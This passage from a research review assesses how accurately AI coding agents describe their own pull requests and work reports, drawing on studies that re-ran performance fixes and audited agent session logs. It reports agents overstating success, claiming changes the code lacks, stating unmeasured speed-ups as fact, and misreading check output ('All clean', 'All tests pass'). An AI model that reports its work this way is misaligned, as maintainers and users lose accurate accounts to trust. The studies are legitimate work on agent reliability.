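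### One claim that held and one that was faster for another reason

Copilot claimed that the code in its pull request 19520 to mlflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, transferred files as a stream of chunks. The measurements fit this claim, since the new version read the same number of bytes with 4,063 read requests instead of 17,215 and took 18% less time.

Another Copilot pull request, number 453 to the photo manager iPhotron, claimed to remove a slowdown in database queries and to load photos on demand instead of all at once. The program got faster, from 2.60 to 2.28 seconds. But it made 3.5 times as many system calls and read 2.5 times as many bytes, when loading less data should reduce both. It also ran 32 threads (parallel strands of work) instead of 19 and used a third more processor time in total. The extra threads plausibly caused the speed-up, though the measurements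 don't prove it.

Timing the code would have confirmed the iPhotron claim, but the new version puts more load on the database and disk. This matters to a maintainer who accepts the change to reduce that load.

### Rejected claims that came with a measurement

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Zhenyu Qi and colleagues re-ran 53 performance fixes. Of these, 23 came from pull requests that projects had rejected even though the text reported a measurement, such as a timing or a memory figure. The researchers had drawn 30 of these rejected pull requests, sampling at random within each programming language, but seven would not run.

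A Claude Opus agent built the old and new versions and ran the same workload three times on each. It could see the description and the claimed numbers, but not whether the project had accepted the change. A claim counted as reproduced if the measured gain was at least half the claimed one:

```
r_m − 1 ≥ ½ (r_c − 1)
```

Here r_c is the claimed speed-up and r_m is the measured one, so a claim of "2x faster" needs a measured speed-up of at least 1.5x. A claim without a number needs a measured speed-up of at least 1.2x.

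Under this fairly lenient rule, 6 of the 23 claims held, 4 held in part and 13 did not. Of the 13 pull requests whose claims did not hold, six made the program slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one didn't contain the change it described. Sixteen descriptions gave a number for the gain, and the measured gain reached that number in only two cases.

One of the failures was in rsbuild, a tool for building websites. According to the pull request's description, a function that removes duplicate file paths had become two to seven times as fast. The function was actually slower at every input size the agent tried, and with 1,000 paths it took two and a half times as long as before.

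These results show that a second measurement may not reproduce a number in a description, but they don't reliably show how often that happens, because the sample is small and includes only rejected work. For 16 of the 23 fixes, the agent also had to create its own workload because the pull request didn't include one it could use.

### Merged speed-ups

The other 30 fixes had been merged, and Qi and colleagues tested them more thoroughly. They ran each version 12 times at three workload sizes and judged the result at the largest. To pass, a fix had to make the code at least 5% faster by a statistically clear margin and reach any number claimed for it.

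Eighteen fixes passed, three were faster but fell short of the number in their descriptions, and nine showed no significant gain or got slower. Of the ten fixes whose descriptions stated a number, four reached it, three fell short, and three showed no gain or got slower.

The researchers caution against comparing 18 of 30 with 6 of 23. They chose the merged fixes by hand, picking ones that included a test and came from projects that were practical to build, and they judged them by a different standard. The gap therefore can't show that maintainers are good at recognising speed-ups that work.

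The tests in these pull requests did little to show whether a claimed gain was real. Of the 28 fixes whose tests could run on the old code, 17 had tests that passed on it too. This can happen even with a performance test. One in a rejected Copilot pull request to rsbuild required a function to process 100 paths within 100 milliseconds, but the old code already did so in about 0.04 milliseconds. The claim "Adds a performance test" was true, but the function would have to become more than 2,000 times slower to fail the test.

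Qi and colleagues also generated new tests for the changed lines and compared the outputs of the two versions. In 14 of the 30 merged fixes, the new code behaved differently in a way the description didn't mention. In 10 of those 14, it failed or returned a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. A faster search in the library java-util missed a key if the user had added the keys in descending order. A rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in when more than 1,024 clients were active.

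Most of these look like bugs the agent didn't notice rather than changes it chose to leave out of the description. Either way, a description that mentions only a speed-up gives a reviewer no reason to check whether the results are still correct.

### How much depends on the workload

Some speed-up claims hold only for some users, because the result depends on input size. With the four keys in its own test, the new java-util search was 9% slower than the old code, but with 600 keys it was 4.8 times as fast. Eight of the 30 merged fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three input sizes.

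An unrepresentative workload can therefore make a good change look bad. In pull request 564 to iPhotron, Google's agent Jules claimed a speed-up from thumbnails generated in advance. BELOW's workload included 500 unrelated files in the thumbnail folder, and the new version took 10.2 seconds, compared with 0.9 for the old one, apparently because it kept listing the folder's contents. That is a real weakness, but a user without unrelated files in the folder might never encounter it. Similarly, a workload that requests each item only once will show no benefit from a cache.

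Both studies probably overstate how often claims fail. Sehgal and colleagues expect errors in their workloads to hide mechanisms that are present. Qi and colleagues note that the merged fixes they could test were mostly small and self-contained, and the gains from such fixes disappear most easily. Neither study could run many changes that need a graphics processor, a live database or an outside service, and nobody knows whether claims about such changes hold more or less often.

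BELOW used Claude models to choose the pull requests, extract the claims and write the workloads, and Claude Code was one of the six agents it tested. Two models classified 66 pull requests as performance work or not and agreed on 91% of them. The researchers had prepared a human check of 300 pull requests but had not carried it out when they published. They describe the 82 results as preliminary and are working through the rest of the 949.

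### False statements and mistaken predictions

A failed speed-up doesn't show that the agent described its work falsely. Only three of the 13 rejected claims that failed come with enough detail to tell what was wrong with the description.

Two pull requests had phantom changes, meaning that the description claimed a change the code didn't contain. One described splitting a program's output into chunks, but the diff had no such change, and the built program was byte-for-byte identical to the old one. The other described a reordering that wasn't in the code.

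In the third, the measurement was faulty. A pull request to an add-on for the 3D program Blender included two profiles, which are records of where a program spends its time, presented as before and after the change. The profiles were real, but both came from the same branch, so comparing them could not show what the change had done. When the researchers ran the two versions, the new one took 57 times as long on a benchmark with many moving parts.

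The other ten could be invented numbers, real measurements on a different machine or workload, or estimates presented as results. Telling these apart would require a session record.

Review discussions sometimes suggest whether a claimed speed-up holds. Copilot proposed caching data in a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim, and a reviewer asked what this would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described." It had stated a prediction as fact, without measuring the gain. "Should reduce repeated lookups; not measured" would have been accurate whatever the size of the gain.

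A pull request can also contain the code it describes without that code having the intended effect. Codex added a cache to wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves, so that zooming would not recompute the frequencies, and the project's owner merged the change after four minutes. The cache code is in the diff, but it checks a field that nothing fills in, so the program still recomputes the frequencies each time it draws decoded audio. Someone comparing the description with the diff could easily conclude that they match.

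### Bug fixes

Testing a claimed bug fix requires recreating the fault, which is harder than timing a function. Large studies have instead counted the fixes that maintainers rejected. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 agent pull requests meant to fix something. Projects closed 26.1% of them without merging, and 15.3% of the closed ones, or about 4% of the total, had an incorrect or incomplete fix.

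The 4% includes only failures that someone noticed and that led to a rejection, so the true share of fixes that don't work is probably higher. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) also lists failure to fix the issue as a reason for rejection, and recommends telling agents how to check that a fix works.

Agents seldom seem to make the most direct check, which is to watch a test fail on the old code and pass on the new. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined step-by-step records of 5,439 patches in which agents had edited tests. Only 471 (8.7%) showed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. In 52% of the patches, the agent made its last necessary edit to the code before it wrote any of the tests that it kept.

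Agents using 18 models wrote those patches for benchmark tasks, so the 8.7% may not apply to public pull requests. Some of the agents may also have reproduced the bug with a command instead of a test. Still, a reviewer who reads "Fixes the crash and adds a test" has little reason to assume that the agent saw that test fail.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran SonarQube, a program that checks code for poor practices and likely errors, on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. The scan found new problems in the changed code, but this kind of scan can't show whether the original bug is gone.

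### Security fixes

The same limit applies to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026), which used Semgrep to scan 675 security-related pull requests from the curated AIDev subset before and after each change. Of these, 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new warning. More than a third of the warnings concerned inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can sometimes use to overload a program. The scan doesn't show whether a pull request fixed the weakness it set out to fix, because a working fix can trigger a new warning and a mere absence of warnings doesn't mean anything was fixed.

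Running the code does not always show whether a security patch works. The usual test is to repeat the known attack and then run the project's tests. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that a bad patch can pass both because it may add a check where the program crashed but leave the underlying error in the code, so a slightly different attack still works.

*P2Patch* (2026) tested automatic repairs of 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. After a patch had passed its initial checks, a second process tried to find another way to exploit the same weakness, and it succeeded in 41% of runs. The patches came from a repair system working on known cases, and no maintainer had reviewed them, so the 41% isn't an error rate for agents' pull requests. But the result shows that a claim that an exploit no longer works can be true even when the program is still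 vulnerable.

For public pull requests, Rooijendijk and colleagues leave the question of incorrect or unsupported security claims to future work.

A direct test of claimed fixes could use much of BELOW's method. Researchers could select pull requests linked to an issue that explains how to reproduce the fault, and give a build agent the issue but not the coding agent's description. The build agent would first have to reproduce the reported failure on the old code, then try the same thing on the new code. It should also vary the conditions, such as how slow the server is in the weather example.

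## Do agents describe their changes less accurately than people do?

People also write descriptions that don't match their code, so an error rate for agents is hard to interpret without one for people. Gong and colleagues note that earlier research studied such mismatches in human commit messages. However, nobody appears to have used the same method to count false claims in both agents' and people's pull requests.

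Two studies from January 2026 come closest to answering this question. Agents score slightly higher than people in one and slightly lower in the other, but the studies compare different texts, and neither checks whether the descriptions are true.

### What the two studies compared

In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) measured how similar pull request descriptions were to the code changes in 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 merged human ones from AIDev. For each pull request, they compared the combined title and description with the combined added and deleted lines. Their simplest measure, TF-IDF, counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. They also compared embeddings from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two language models trained on both prose and code.

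In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Dung Pham and Taher Ghaleb of Trent University sampled 647 agent and 571 human pull requests from the same dataset. They used an embedding model called GistEmbed to make two comparisons. For commit messages, they had another model write a message from the diff and measured how similar the real message was to it. For whole pull requests, they compared the description with the commit messages.

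| Texts compared | Method | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and diff | TF-IDF, mean | 0.125 | 0.101 |
| Description and diff | CodeBERT, mean | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Description and diff | GraphCodeBERT, mean | 0.825 | 0.782 |
| Commit message and a message generated from the diff | GistEmbed, median | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Description and commit messages | GistEmbed, median | 0.86 | 0.88 |

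Agents score higher than people in the first three rows, the only ones that compare a pull request's description with its code. People do better in the last row, but it doesn't involve the code, so the results don't contradict each other.

Comparing a description with commit messages is a poor test of accuracy because both texts can contain the same error. In the weather example, the agent's description listed a README update that was not in the diff. If the commit message had also listed that update, the false claim would have raised the similarity score.

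An accurate description can also score badly because the commit messages contain so little information. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), a study of how to recognise agents by their writing, found that 97% of Copilot's pull requests start with a commit called "Initial plan", which gives no information about the change. Codex's commit messages had a median length of 35 characters. Pham and Ghaleb found that longer commit messages were the best predictor of a high score for an agent's description, as we would expect if the score partly measures how informative the commit messages are.

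Pham and Ghaleb interpret the 0.86 as a sign that agents struggle to combine several commits into one summary. But the median agent pull request in their data has only one commit, so at least half of them had nothing to combine. The difference from people is also small. The effect size is 0.04, which means that whether an agent or a person wrote the pull request accounts for about 4% of the variation in the scores' ranks.

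For commit messages, the effect size was 0.12. GPT-4o graded the messages against criteria for good commit messages and gave agents a median of 4 out of 10 and people a median of 2. The difference may partly reflect length. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared commits within the same repositories and found that Claude Code's typical message had 73 words and a person's had 10. A ten-word message can be accurate but give a grader little to credit. Pham and Ghaleb also warn that a language model may favour text written by language models.

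### The effect of leaving out unmerged work

Ogenrwot and Businge used only merged pull requests, which excludes most of the agents' worst descriptions. Gong and colleagues flagged 406 pull requests as serious mismatches, and the merge rates they report imply that at least 70% of these closed without merging. Nearly all of Copilot's flagged pull requests went unmerged, including any drafts it abandoned.

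Scoring only merged pull requests makes sense for measuring how well agents describe finished work, since it excludes drafts that stopped at the planning stage. But a maintainer reviewing a new pull request doesn't yet know whether it will merge, and the scores for merged work are likely to make the agent's description look more reliable than it is.

Excluding rejected pull requests removes a smaller share of people's work than of agents'. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, 76.8% of agents' closed pull requests were merged, compared with 82.8% of people's. If rejected pull requests have worse descriptions in both groups, excluding them improves the agents' results more.

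### Why a similar text can be false

The invented descriptions "This change adds tests for the download code" and "This change adds no tests for the download code" contradict each other, yet they will get about the same score when compared with the same pull request's diff.

Embedding models are known to handle negation poorly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which get a high similarity score despite their opposite meanings. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most of the general-purpose models tested did not rate a headline as much more similar to its paraphrase than to its negation.

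Negation can even raise the similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes two sentences about grant funding that differed only in the words "very well" and had a similarity of 0.96. When the researchers negated one sentence, the similarity rose to 0.98. These examples come from models for ordinary prose, not CodeBERT, but they show that a high similarity between two texts doesn't mean they agree.

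Another problem is that Ogenrwot and Businge removed the plus and minus signs that distinguish added lines from deleted ones in the diffs. A pull request that adds a test therefore produces the same text as one that deletes it, so the description "Adds a test" gets the same score for both.

Their CodeBERT scores are also hard to interpret because nearly all are high. Ogenrwot and Businge take this as a sign that both agents and people capture the meaning of their changes. But *Isotropy Matters* (2024) found that CodeBERT's embeddings are highly anisotropic, meaning they point in similar directions. This can give even unrelated texts a high cosine similarity, as *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) explains.

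None of the 24,014 agent pull requests had a CodeBERT score below 0.72. More than 100 of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged as mismatches had merged, so they are probably in this sample. Some of those flags were false alarms, but most were probably correct, so pull requests with real mismatches probably still scored at least 0.72.

Ogenrwot and Businge don't report a baseline such as the average score when each description is paired with the diff of another, randomly chosen pull request. If that baseline were 0.60, an average of 0.93 would show that descriptions are closely related to their own code, but if it were 0.92, the score would show almost nothing.

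The gap between agents and people on CodeBERT is 0.007, about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group. The gap also varies across the range, and the top quarter starts at 0.962 for human descriptions and 0.961 for agents'. On GraphCodeBERT the gap is larger, about half a standard deviation, and agents score higher throughout the middle of the range.

The agents' lead may come from style, though neither study tested this. A description that lists the changed functions and files by name shares more text with the diff than one that explains why the change was needed. "Adds `retry_download` to `fetch.py`" will probably score higher than "Stops the program crashing when the server refuses a connection", even if both are true.

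Similarity scores could still be useful for comparing groups if more accurate descriptions scored higher on average. The evidence on that is discouraging, because the embedding model that Gong and colleagues tested was hardly better at finding mismatches than flagging every pull request.

### A judge that gave agents more credit

An LLM judge can tell "adds tests" from "adds no tests", but it may be swayed by how a pull request is written. *VeeReview*, by Gabriel Dautovi and Jie Wu of Michigan Technological University, provides some evidence of this. Dautovi and Wu asked whether a pull request contained evidence that somebody had checked the change, which a judge has to decide partly from the description. They didn't measure whether the descriptions were accurate.

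The study matched 1,454 agent pull requests from AIDev with human ones from the same repositories, created within 90 days of each other and similar in size where possible. It then checked each pull request for four kinds of evidence, each suited to a different kind of change. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged three of them from the description, the diff and some automatically extracted facts.

A fixed rule decided the fourth, which concerns unit tests (tests of a small part of the program). The rule gives credit if the pull request changes the program's code and either includes a test file or comes from a repository that has a test file with a similar name. It doesn't use the description's wording.

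The table shows how often pull requests received credit, among those to which each kind of evidence applied.

| Evidence | Decided by | Agents | People | Gap in points | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change meets a stated requirement | Model | 26.8% | 10.0% | 16.8 | 6.8 |
| Tests of the whole system | Model | 33.0% | 15.0% | 18.0 | 10.7 |
| Tests of how components work together | Model | 28.0% | 11.7% | 16.3 | 10.8 |
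| Unit tests | Rule | 57.7% | 51.6% | 6.1 | −1.2 |

Dautovi and Wu had predicted the opposite, that agents would submit changes without matching evidence more often than people. Agents had a smaller advantage, 3 to 13 percentage points, on the outcome chosen in advance, the share of changes with no evidence of a check. For tests of how components work together, that advantage could have been due to chance.

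The adjustment accounts for three differences between the groups. Agents linked to an issue in 29.7% of pull requests and people in 11.6%. Agents included tests in 32.5% and people in 23.7%, and the agents' changes were somewhat larger. Dautovi and Wu sorted the pull requests into categories by these features and recalculated each group's rate as if both groups had the same mix:

```
adjusted rate = w1 × r1 + w2 × r2 + ... + wk × rk
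```

Here r is the group's rate in a category, and w is that category's share of all pull requests, from agents and people combined.

After this adjustment, the gap on unit tests disappeared, while the gaps on the three model-decided measures shrank by 34% to 60% but remained. The unit-test result calls for some caution because adjusting for test files removes part of what the rule measures. Adjusting only for issue links and size left a gap of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 7.1), so agents may have a small real advantage on unit tests.

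Dautovi and Wu conclude that a measure of this kind partly reflects how a pull request is presented. An agent's description often has a summary, a linked issue and a section on testing, while a person may have done the same checks and written one line. A judge that looks for evidence in the text will give the agent more credit.

But the results don't prove that presentation caused the remaining gaps. The rule and the model assess different kinds of evidence, so agents might be no better than people at supplying unit tests but still do more to check the whole system.

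### How the judge compared with human readers

The judge also failed the accuracy test that Dautovi and Wu had set for it, which required 80% agreement between VeeReview and human labels on each kind of evidence. Two people who had not worked on the project labelled 25 of the pull requests, then settled their disagreements with the first author. VeeReview's agreement with the final labels ranged from 4% to 60%, and even the rule for unit tests reached only 44%.

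The human labels were not a reliable standard either. The two raters' agreement was little better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.154. One rater appears to have been influenced by whether the project had accepted the change, crediting 20 of the 21 merged pull requests with meeting the requirement but only one of the four unmerged ones.

Compared with the final labels, VeeReview wrongly withheld credit in 38% of cases for people and 23% for agents. In this small sample, its errors added about 20 points to the agents' apparent advantage, more than any gap in the full study. Compared with one rater's original labels, the errors added 11 points to that advantage, and compared with the other's, they reduced it by one point. VeeReview's errors could therefore account for the whole gap between agents and people or none of it.

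The judge was also inconsistent. When Dautovi and Wu ran it repeatedly on 19 pull requests with identical settings, a quarter of its verdicts changed between runs. Its explanations also contained the kind of errors that researchers might use it to find. It wrote 77 times that a pull request had added no test. In 21 of those cases, the diff contained a test file, and the judge's instructions had included that fact.

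Qwen3-32B's failure on one task doesn't rule out LLM judges, since it is far from the strongest model available in 2026. But a stronger model could still be influenced by presentation. Researchers can test for this by giving the judge the same diff with the original description, with no description, and with a rewrite that makes the same claims in another style. If its verdict on the code differs between versions, the writing is affecting the score.

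A description's confident tone or tidy headings can influence a judge of its accuracy. To reduce that influence, a researcher could rewrite each claim as a plain statement, such as "The pull request changes the README", and give the judge only that statement and the diff.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would start with pull requests from the same repositories, because projects differ in their rules, templates and habits. Neither of the two similarity studies matched pull requests this way. AIDev draws its agent pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars and its human ones from repositories with more than 500. Ghaleb counted only 810 repositories that contain both kinds.

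A fair comparison should also use similar tasks for agents and people. According to Pham and Ghaleb, features make up 42.8% of agents' pull requests and 28.5% of people's. After features and bug fixes, agents work most on documentation and tests, while people do more build-system work and routine maintenance. A documentation change is usually easier to describe than a build-system change, so a difference in accuracy could come from the type of work rather than the author.

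Matching narrows the range of projects a study covers. Dautovi and Wu started with 3,760 agent pull requests and found no suitable human pull request to match 2,194 of them. Codex accounted for 78.5% of the scored pull requests they left out, but only 29.5% of those they kept. Their comparison therefore applies to projects where agents and people work side by side, not to the many projects where one developer runs Codex alone. Giving the same issues to agents and developers would match the tasks exactly, though the developers would know they were in a study.

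Researchers comparing agents with people would need to label each claim separately, because a single label for a whole description penalises those who write more. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, a description with n claims has a 1 − 0.98^n chance of containing at least one false claim, which is about 4% for two claims and 18% for ten. Whoever wrote the longer description would look more than four times as unreliable, even though the claims in both are equally likely to be true.

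Counting only false claims would favor authors who say little, so the study would also have to record how many of the significant changes in each diff the description mentions. Agents might, for example, make more false claims per description but omit fewer significant changes, and a single similarity score would not show both differences.

Narrow questions also make it easier for human readers to agree. In the study by Gong and colleagues, two annotators judged whether descriptions matched their diffs and agreed with a kappa of 0.892. Dautovi and Wu's raters had to decide whether a change came with suitable evidence, which leaves much more room for opinion.

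Readers should not know who wrote each description, but this is hard to hide. Ghaleb trained a program to tell agent pull requests from human ones. Using only the title and description, with the agents' names and signatures removed, it reached an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.65 using only the code. An experienced reviewer can probably recognise an agent's style too, which is another reason to present each claim as a plain statement.

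A study comparing agents with people would need a fairly large sample. Suppose 4% of agents' descriptions and 2% of people's contain a serious false claim. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 1,100 descriptions from each group, or more if many come from the same repositories. The total of about 2,200 is more than twice the 974 pull requests that Gong and colleagues read.

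### Finding text that people wrote alone

The hardest part of comparing agents with people is finding human descriptions that are known to be free of AI writing. Researchers usually classify a pull request as human because they found no sign of an agent. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* calls this "an inference by exclusion", and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) acknowledges that its human group is, strictly speaking, the pull requests without detected agent markers.

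Both similarity studies used AIDev's human sample, which contains some agent work. Ghaleb searched its 6,618 pull requests for explicit signs of AI authorship, such as a co-author line that names an agent, and found them in 334 (5.0%). His program, which had no access to those signs, rated 693 (10.5%) as more likely to be an agent's work than a person's. Ghaleb treats the 10.5% as an upper limit, but both methods could miss a pull request if the developer asked an assistant for a short, plain description.

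Hidden agent work makes the two groups look more alike. If a is the agents' error rate, h is the rate for people working alone, and u is the share of the "human" group that agents actually wrote, then:

```
measured gap = (1 − u) × (a − h)
```

If hidden agent work has the same error rate as other agent work and makes up 5% of the pull requests counted as human, the measured gap is 95% of the real gap. The problem is therefore minor for data from early 2025. If the hidden share were 50%, a study would find only half of the real gap. The share in newer data is unknown, but it is probably higher because many more developers now use agents.

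Software can't reliably filter out agents' work that carries no signature. Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on 2.7 million commits after removing the agents' signatures. Of the commits that the best detector flagged as an agent's, only 33% had originally carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may have been agents' unsigned commits, but the researchers couldn't tell.

Older text avoids the problem of hidden AI use. Horikawa and colleagues collected 2.5 million human commits from before the first public preview of GitHub Copilot in June 2021, when AI assistance was rare. But human commits have since changed, with longer messages and more changed lines per file. Differences between an agent's description from 2026 and a person's from 2020 might therefore be due to when they were written rather than who wrote them. They recommend comparing agents with people from the same repositories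 and period, but recent human commits may include hidden AI use.

A study could compare agents with both people writing in 2020 and unmarked authors from 2026. If agents made more false claims than either group, neither hidden AI use nor changing habits would easily explain the result. For a cleaner test, researchers could pay developers to make changes in their own projects and write the descriptions on a computer without an AI assistant. The sample would be small and somewhat artificial, but the researchers would know who wrote every sentence.

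## How often are agents' reports false when a record of the work exists?

In a sample of 435 reports that coding agents gave their users, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. Yang and colleagues checked each report against the session record up to that point.

These are work reports, the messages in which an agent tells its user what it did and found. The 37% shows how an agent's account of its work can fare when somebody checks it against the whole session, but it is not an error rate for pull request descriptions.

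### The sample and the standard

The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Developers join by installing a tool from Entire that stores session records alongside commits. By September 2026, SWE-chat had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The developers all chose to publish their logs, so they may not be typical users. The dataset may also be missing sessions whose output nobody committed.

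Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. They removed messages that weren't work reports or that they couldn't classify, which left 435 reports. One author labelled the claims in each report and another verified the labels.

The researchers counted a claim as "unfaithful" if the record contradicted it or it went beyond what the record established. The lack of a test wasn't enough by itself to make a claim unfaithful. When evidence was missing, they left the claim unresolved and didn't count it against the report, so the true share could be higher than 37%. Chance variation alone gives a range of about 33% to 42%. The researchers say the figure describes their sample and isn't an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

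### What the agents got wrong

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims from their separate set of challenged and admitted errors into four types of error. A few claims belong to more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | A fix that doesn't fix the problem |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | A wrong count, or a check result that the output doesn't support |
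| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | A guess about the cause, stated as fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A health check of the old version, credited to the new one |

In one case of overstated success, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables when the program started, and told the user, "This ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged the claim, the agent re-read its routine and found that it discarded every database command. The routine split a file of commands into chunks and skipped any that began with a comment, which every chunk did.

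The new calls were real, and a reviewer would have found them in the diff. Only the claim about their effect was false.

Another agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and untidy formatting, but filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". The only remaining line was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." But Biome can print that line even when it has found problems, because the line means only that the check ran and changed nothing. A later check found a formatting error. This is a misreported observation, though in the same report the agent accurately described two other checks that had passed.

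Most overstated successes also involved real work. In 110 of the claims, the agent had finished part of the job but reported finishing all of it. In 71, the code failed under a condition that the agent had said it would handle. In 56, including the database case, the agent treated a completed step as proof of the final result.

In one case of misattributed evidence, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on a live service. The service was healthy but still running the older version. The two misplaced pushes that caused phantom changes, r6748 and r4055, come from the same collection.

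The 69.3% may overstate the share of all false claims that exaggerate success. A user who restarts a server and gets the same error will complain. Users are less likely to notice a wrong explanation if the program works, and few would object to a report that undersells the work.

### Why the rate is so far above 1.7%

Gong and colleagues flagged 1.7% of pull request descriptions as serious mismatches. Several differences between the studies help explain the gap between the two figures, but no data exist to estimate how much each contributes.

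The first is how much error was needed. Gong and colleagues judged each description as a whole and counted partly accurate ones as aligned, whereas a work report was among the 162 if it had even one bad claim. This can't explain the whole gap, because 57 of the 435 reports (13%) had three or more bad claims.

The evidence also differs. A diff can't show that Biome's output had been filtered, or that the server still failed after a restart. A formula that checks whether the right kinds of files changed would probably have passed the database fix.

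The session study also counts unsupported claims, which may turn out to be true. The agent didn't have enough evidence for "All clean" when it wrote it, so the claim would have been unsupported even if the later check had found nothing. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the 162 reports contained a claim that the record contradicted.

Finally, the samples have little in common. The pull requests were made before August 2025, mostly by Codex, while the SWE-chat sessions are from 2026 and mostly used Claude Code. People read and judged the work reports, but an imperfect formula scored the pull request descriptions. A work report can also come in the middle of a session, before the user can object, while a pull request may come after several rounds of correction.

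### From one claim to a whole report

As with descriptions, a modest error rate per claim can produce a high error rate per report. A report with six independent claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error if the error rate is 5% per claim, and a 39% chance if it is 8%. The work reports averaged 5.8 claims that the annotators could settle, so an error rate of about 8% per claim would be enough to produce the 37%.

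The actual rate per claim was higher. Yang and colleagues don't state it, but the accuracy scores they publish for their automatic checker imply that 484 of 2,356 claims, or about 20%, were false or unsupported. If these errors had been spread evenly, they would have affected about 73% of the reports. They affected only half that many because they were clustered. Of the affected reports, 62 had one bad claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. For the total to reach 484, the last group must have averaged about six per report.

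Of the 162 reports with a false claim, 100 contained at least one more, so a user who finds one has good reason to check the report's other claims.

A second study of SWE-chat tried to measure the rate per claim directly, which proved hard to automate. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) extracted 20,641 claims from the final messages of sessions. They matched some to the log with simple rules and gave most of the rest to a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Together these steps marked 35.3% of the claims as unsupported. When a person labelled 99 of the claims that the model had judged, the two agreed on only 56%. The model had accepted 66 of the 99 as supported, while the person accepted 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%.

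In one of their hand-checked cases, an agent reported "All tests pass" in a session where it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Someone checking only a CI log could miss this. In another case, an agent reported "Created PR #117", but the log showed it inspecting a CI run and reading configuration files, with no command to create a pull request.

### Do false reports end up in pull requests?

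The agent writes its report for the person who assigned the work and the pull request description for the project's maintainers. The two texts may not contain the same claims. At launch, for example, OpenAI instructed Codex to include evidence of testing in its final message to the user and leave it out of the pull request.

Some errors in agents' reports have no obvious place in a pull request description. An agent has little reason to write "Pushed changes to remote" there, since the pull request couldn't exist if nothing had been pushed. But a false claim about the effect of a change can appear unaltered in both texts. "Ensures tables exist" would be an ordinary line in a description, and if the agent falsely believed it when writing the report, it would believe it when writing the description too.

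In one documented case, an agent's error reached the project's files. The agent created four new to-do items and told the user that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14. The user asked how that was possible. The agent recounted, found 10, and corrected `STATE.md`, which also had the wrong total. The correction later reached the project through a pull request. If the user had not noticed the mistake, the wrong number could have gone in instead.

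This is one case, and it concerns a file rather than a description. Yang and colleagues leave to future work whether false claims carry over into later stages of a project, so the rate for descriptions could be higher or lower than their 37%. It could be lower because the user may catch an error before it reaches the description, or higher because an agent can add new errors when it summarises a long session for the maintainers.

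The AgentLogs dataset could help answer this question. Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agent platform between May 2025 and September 2026, along with 317,878 pull requests that agents worked on. A researcher could list the claims in an agent's final message, note which ones reappear in the pull request description, and check both sets against the session log. The answer would apply mainly to Copilot, whose agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs.

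### What developers complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, from September 2024 to April 2026. Some sessions came from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports conversations with agents. Using the language model GPT-5.4, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In a human check of 200 of these episodes, the precision was 93%.

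The agent misreported its own work in 22.6% of the episodes. In one, a developer asked an agent to verify a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked. The developer's next message was an error showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed.

That percentage is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared directly with the 37%. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. Yang and colleagues found a bad claim in 37% of reports, even though they read only one report per session. The datasets and standards differ, but part of the gap is probably due to users not noticing or not mentioning many false claims.

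Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share that involved misreporting rose. That share can rise even when agents misreport less often. For example, if episodes fall from 100 to 50 over the same number of messages and those with misreporting fall from 20 to 13, the share rises from 20% to 26%. Tang and colleagues don't say whether misreporting per message went up or down.

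Part of the rise may also come from a change in the sample. Misreporting made up 26.7% of episodes with command-line agents and 20.4% of episodes with agents inside a code editor, and command-line sessions became more common in later months. The share still rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

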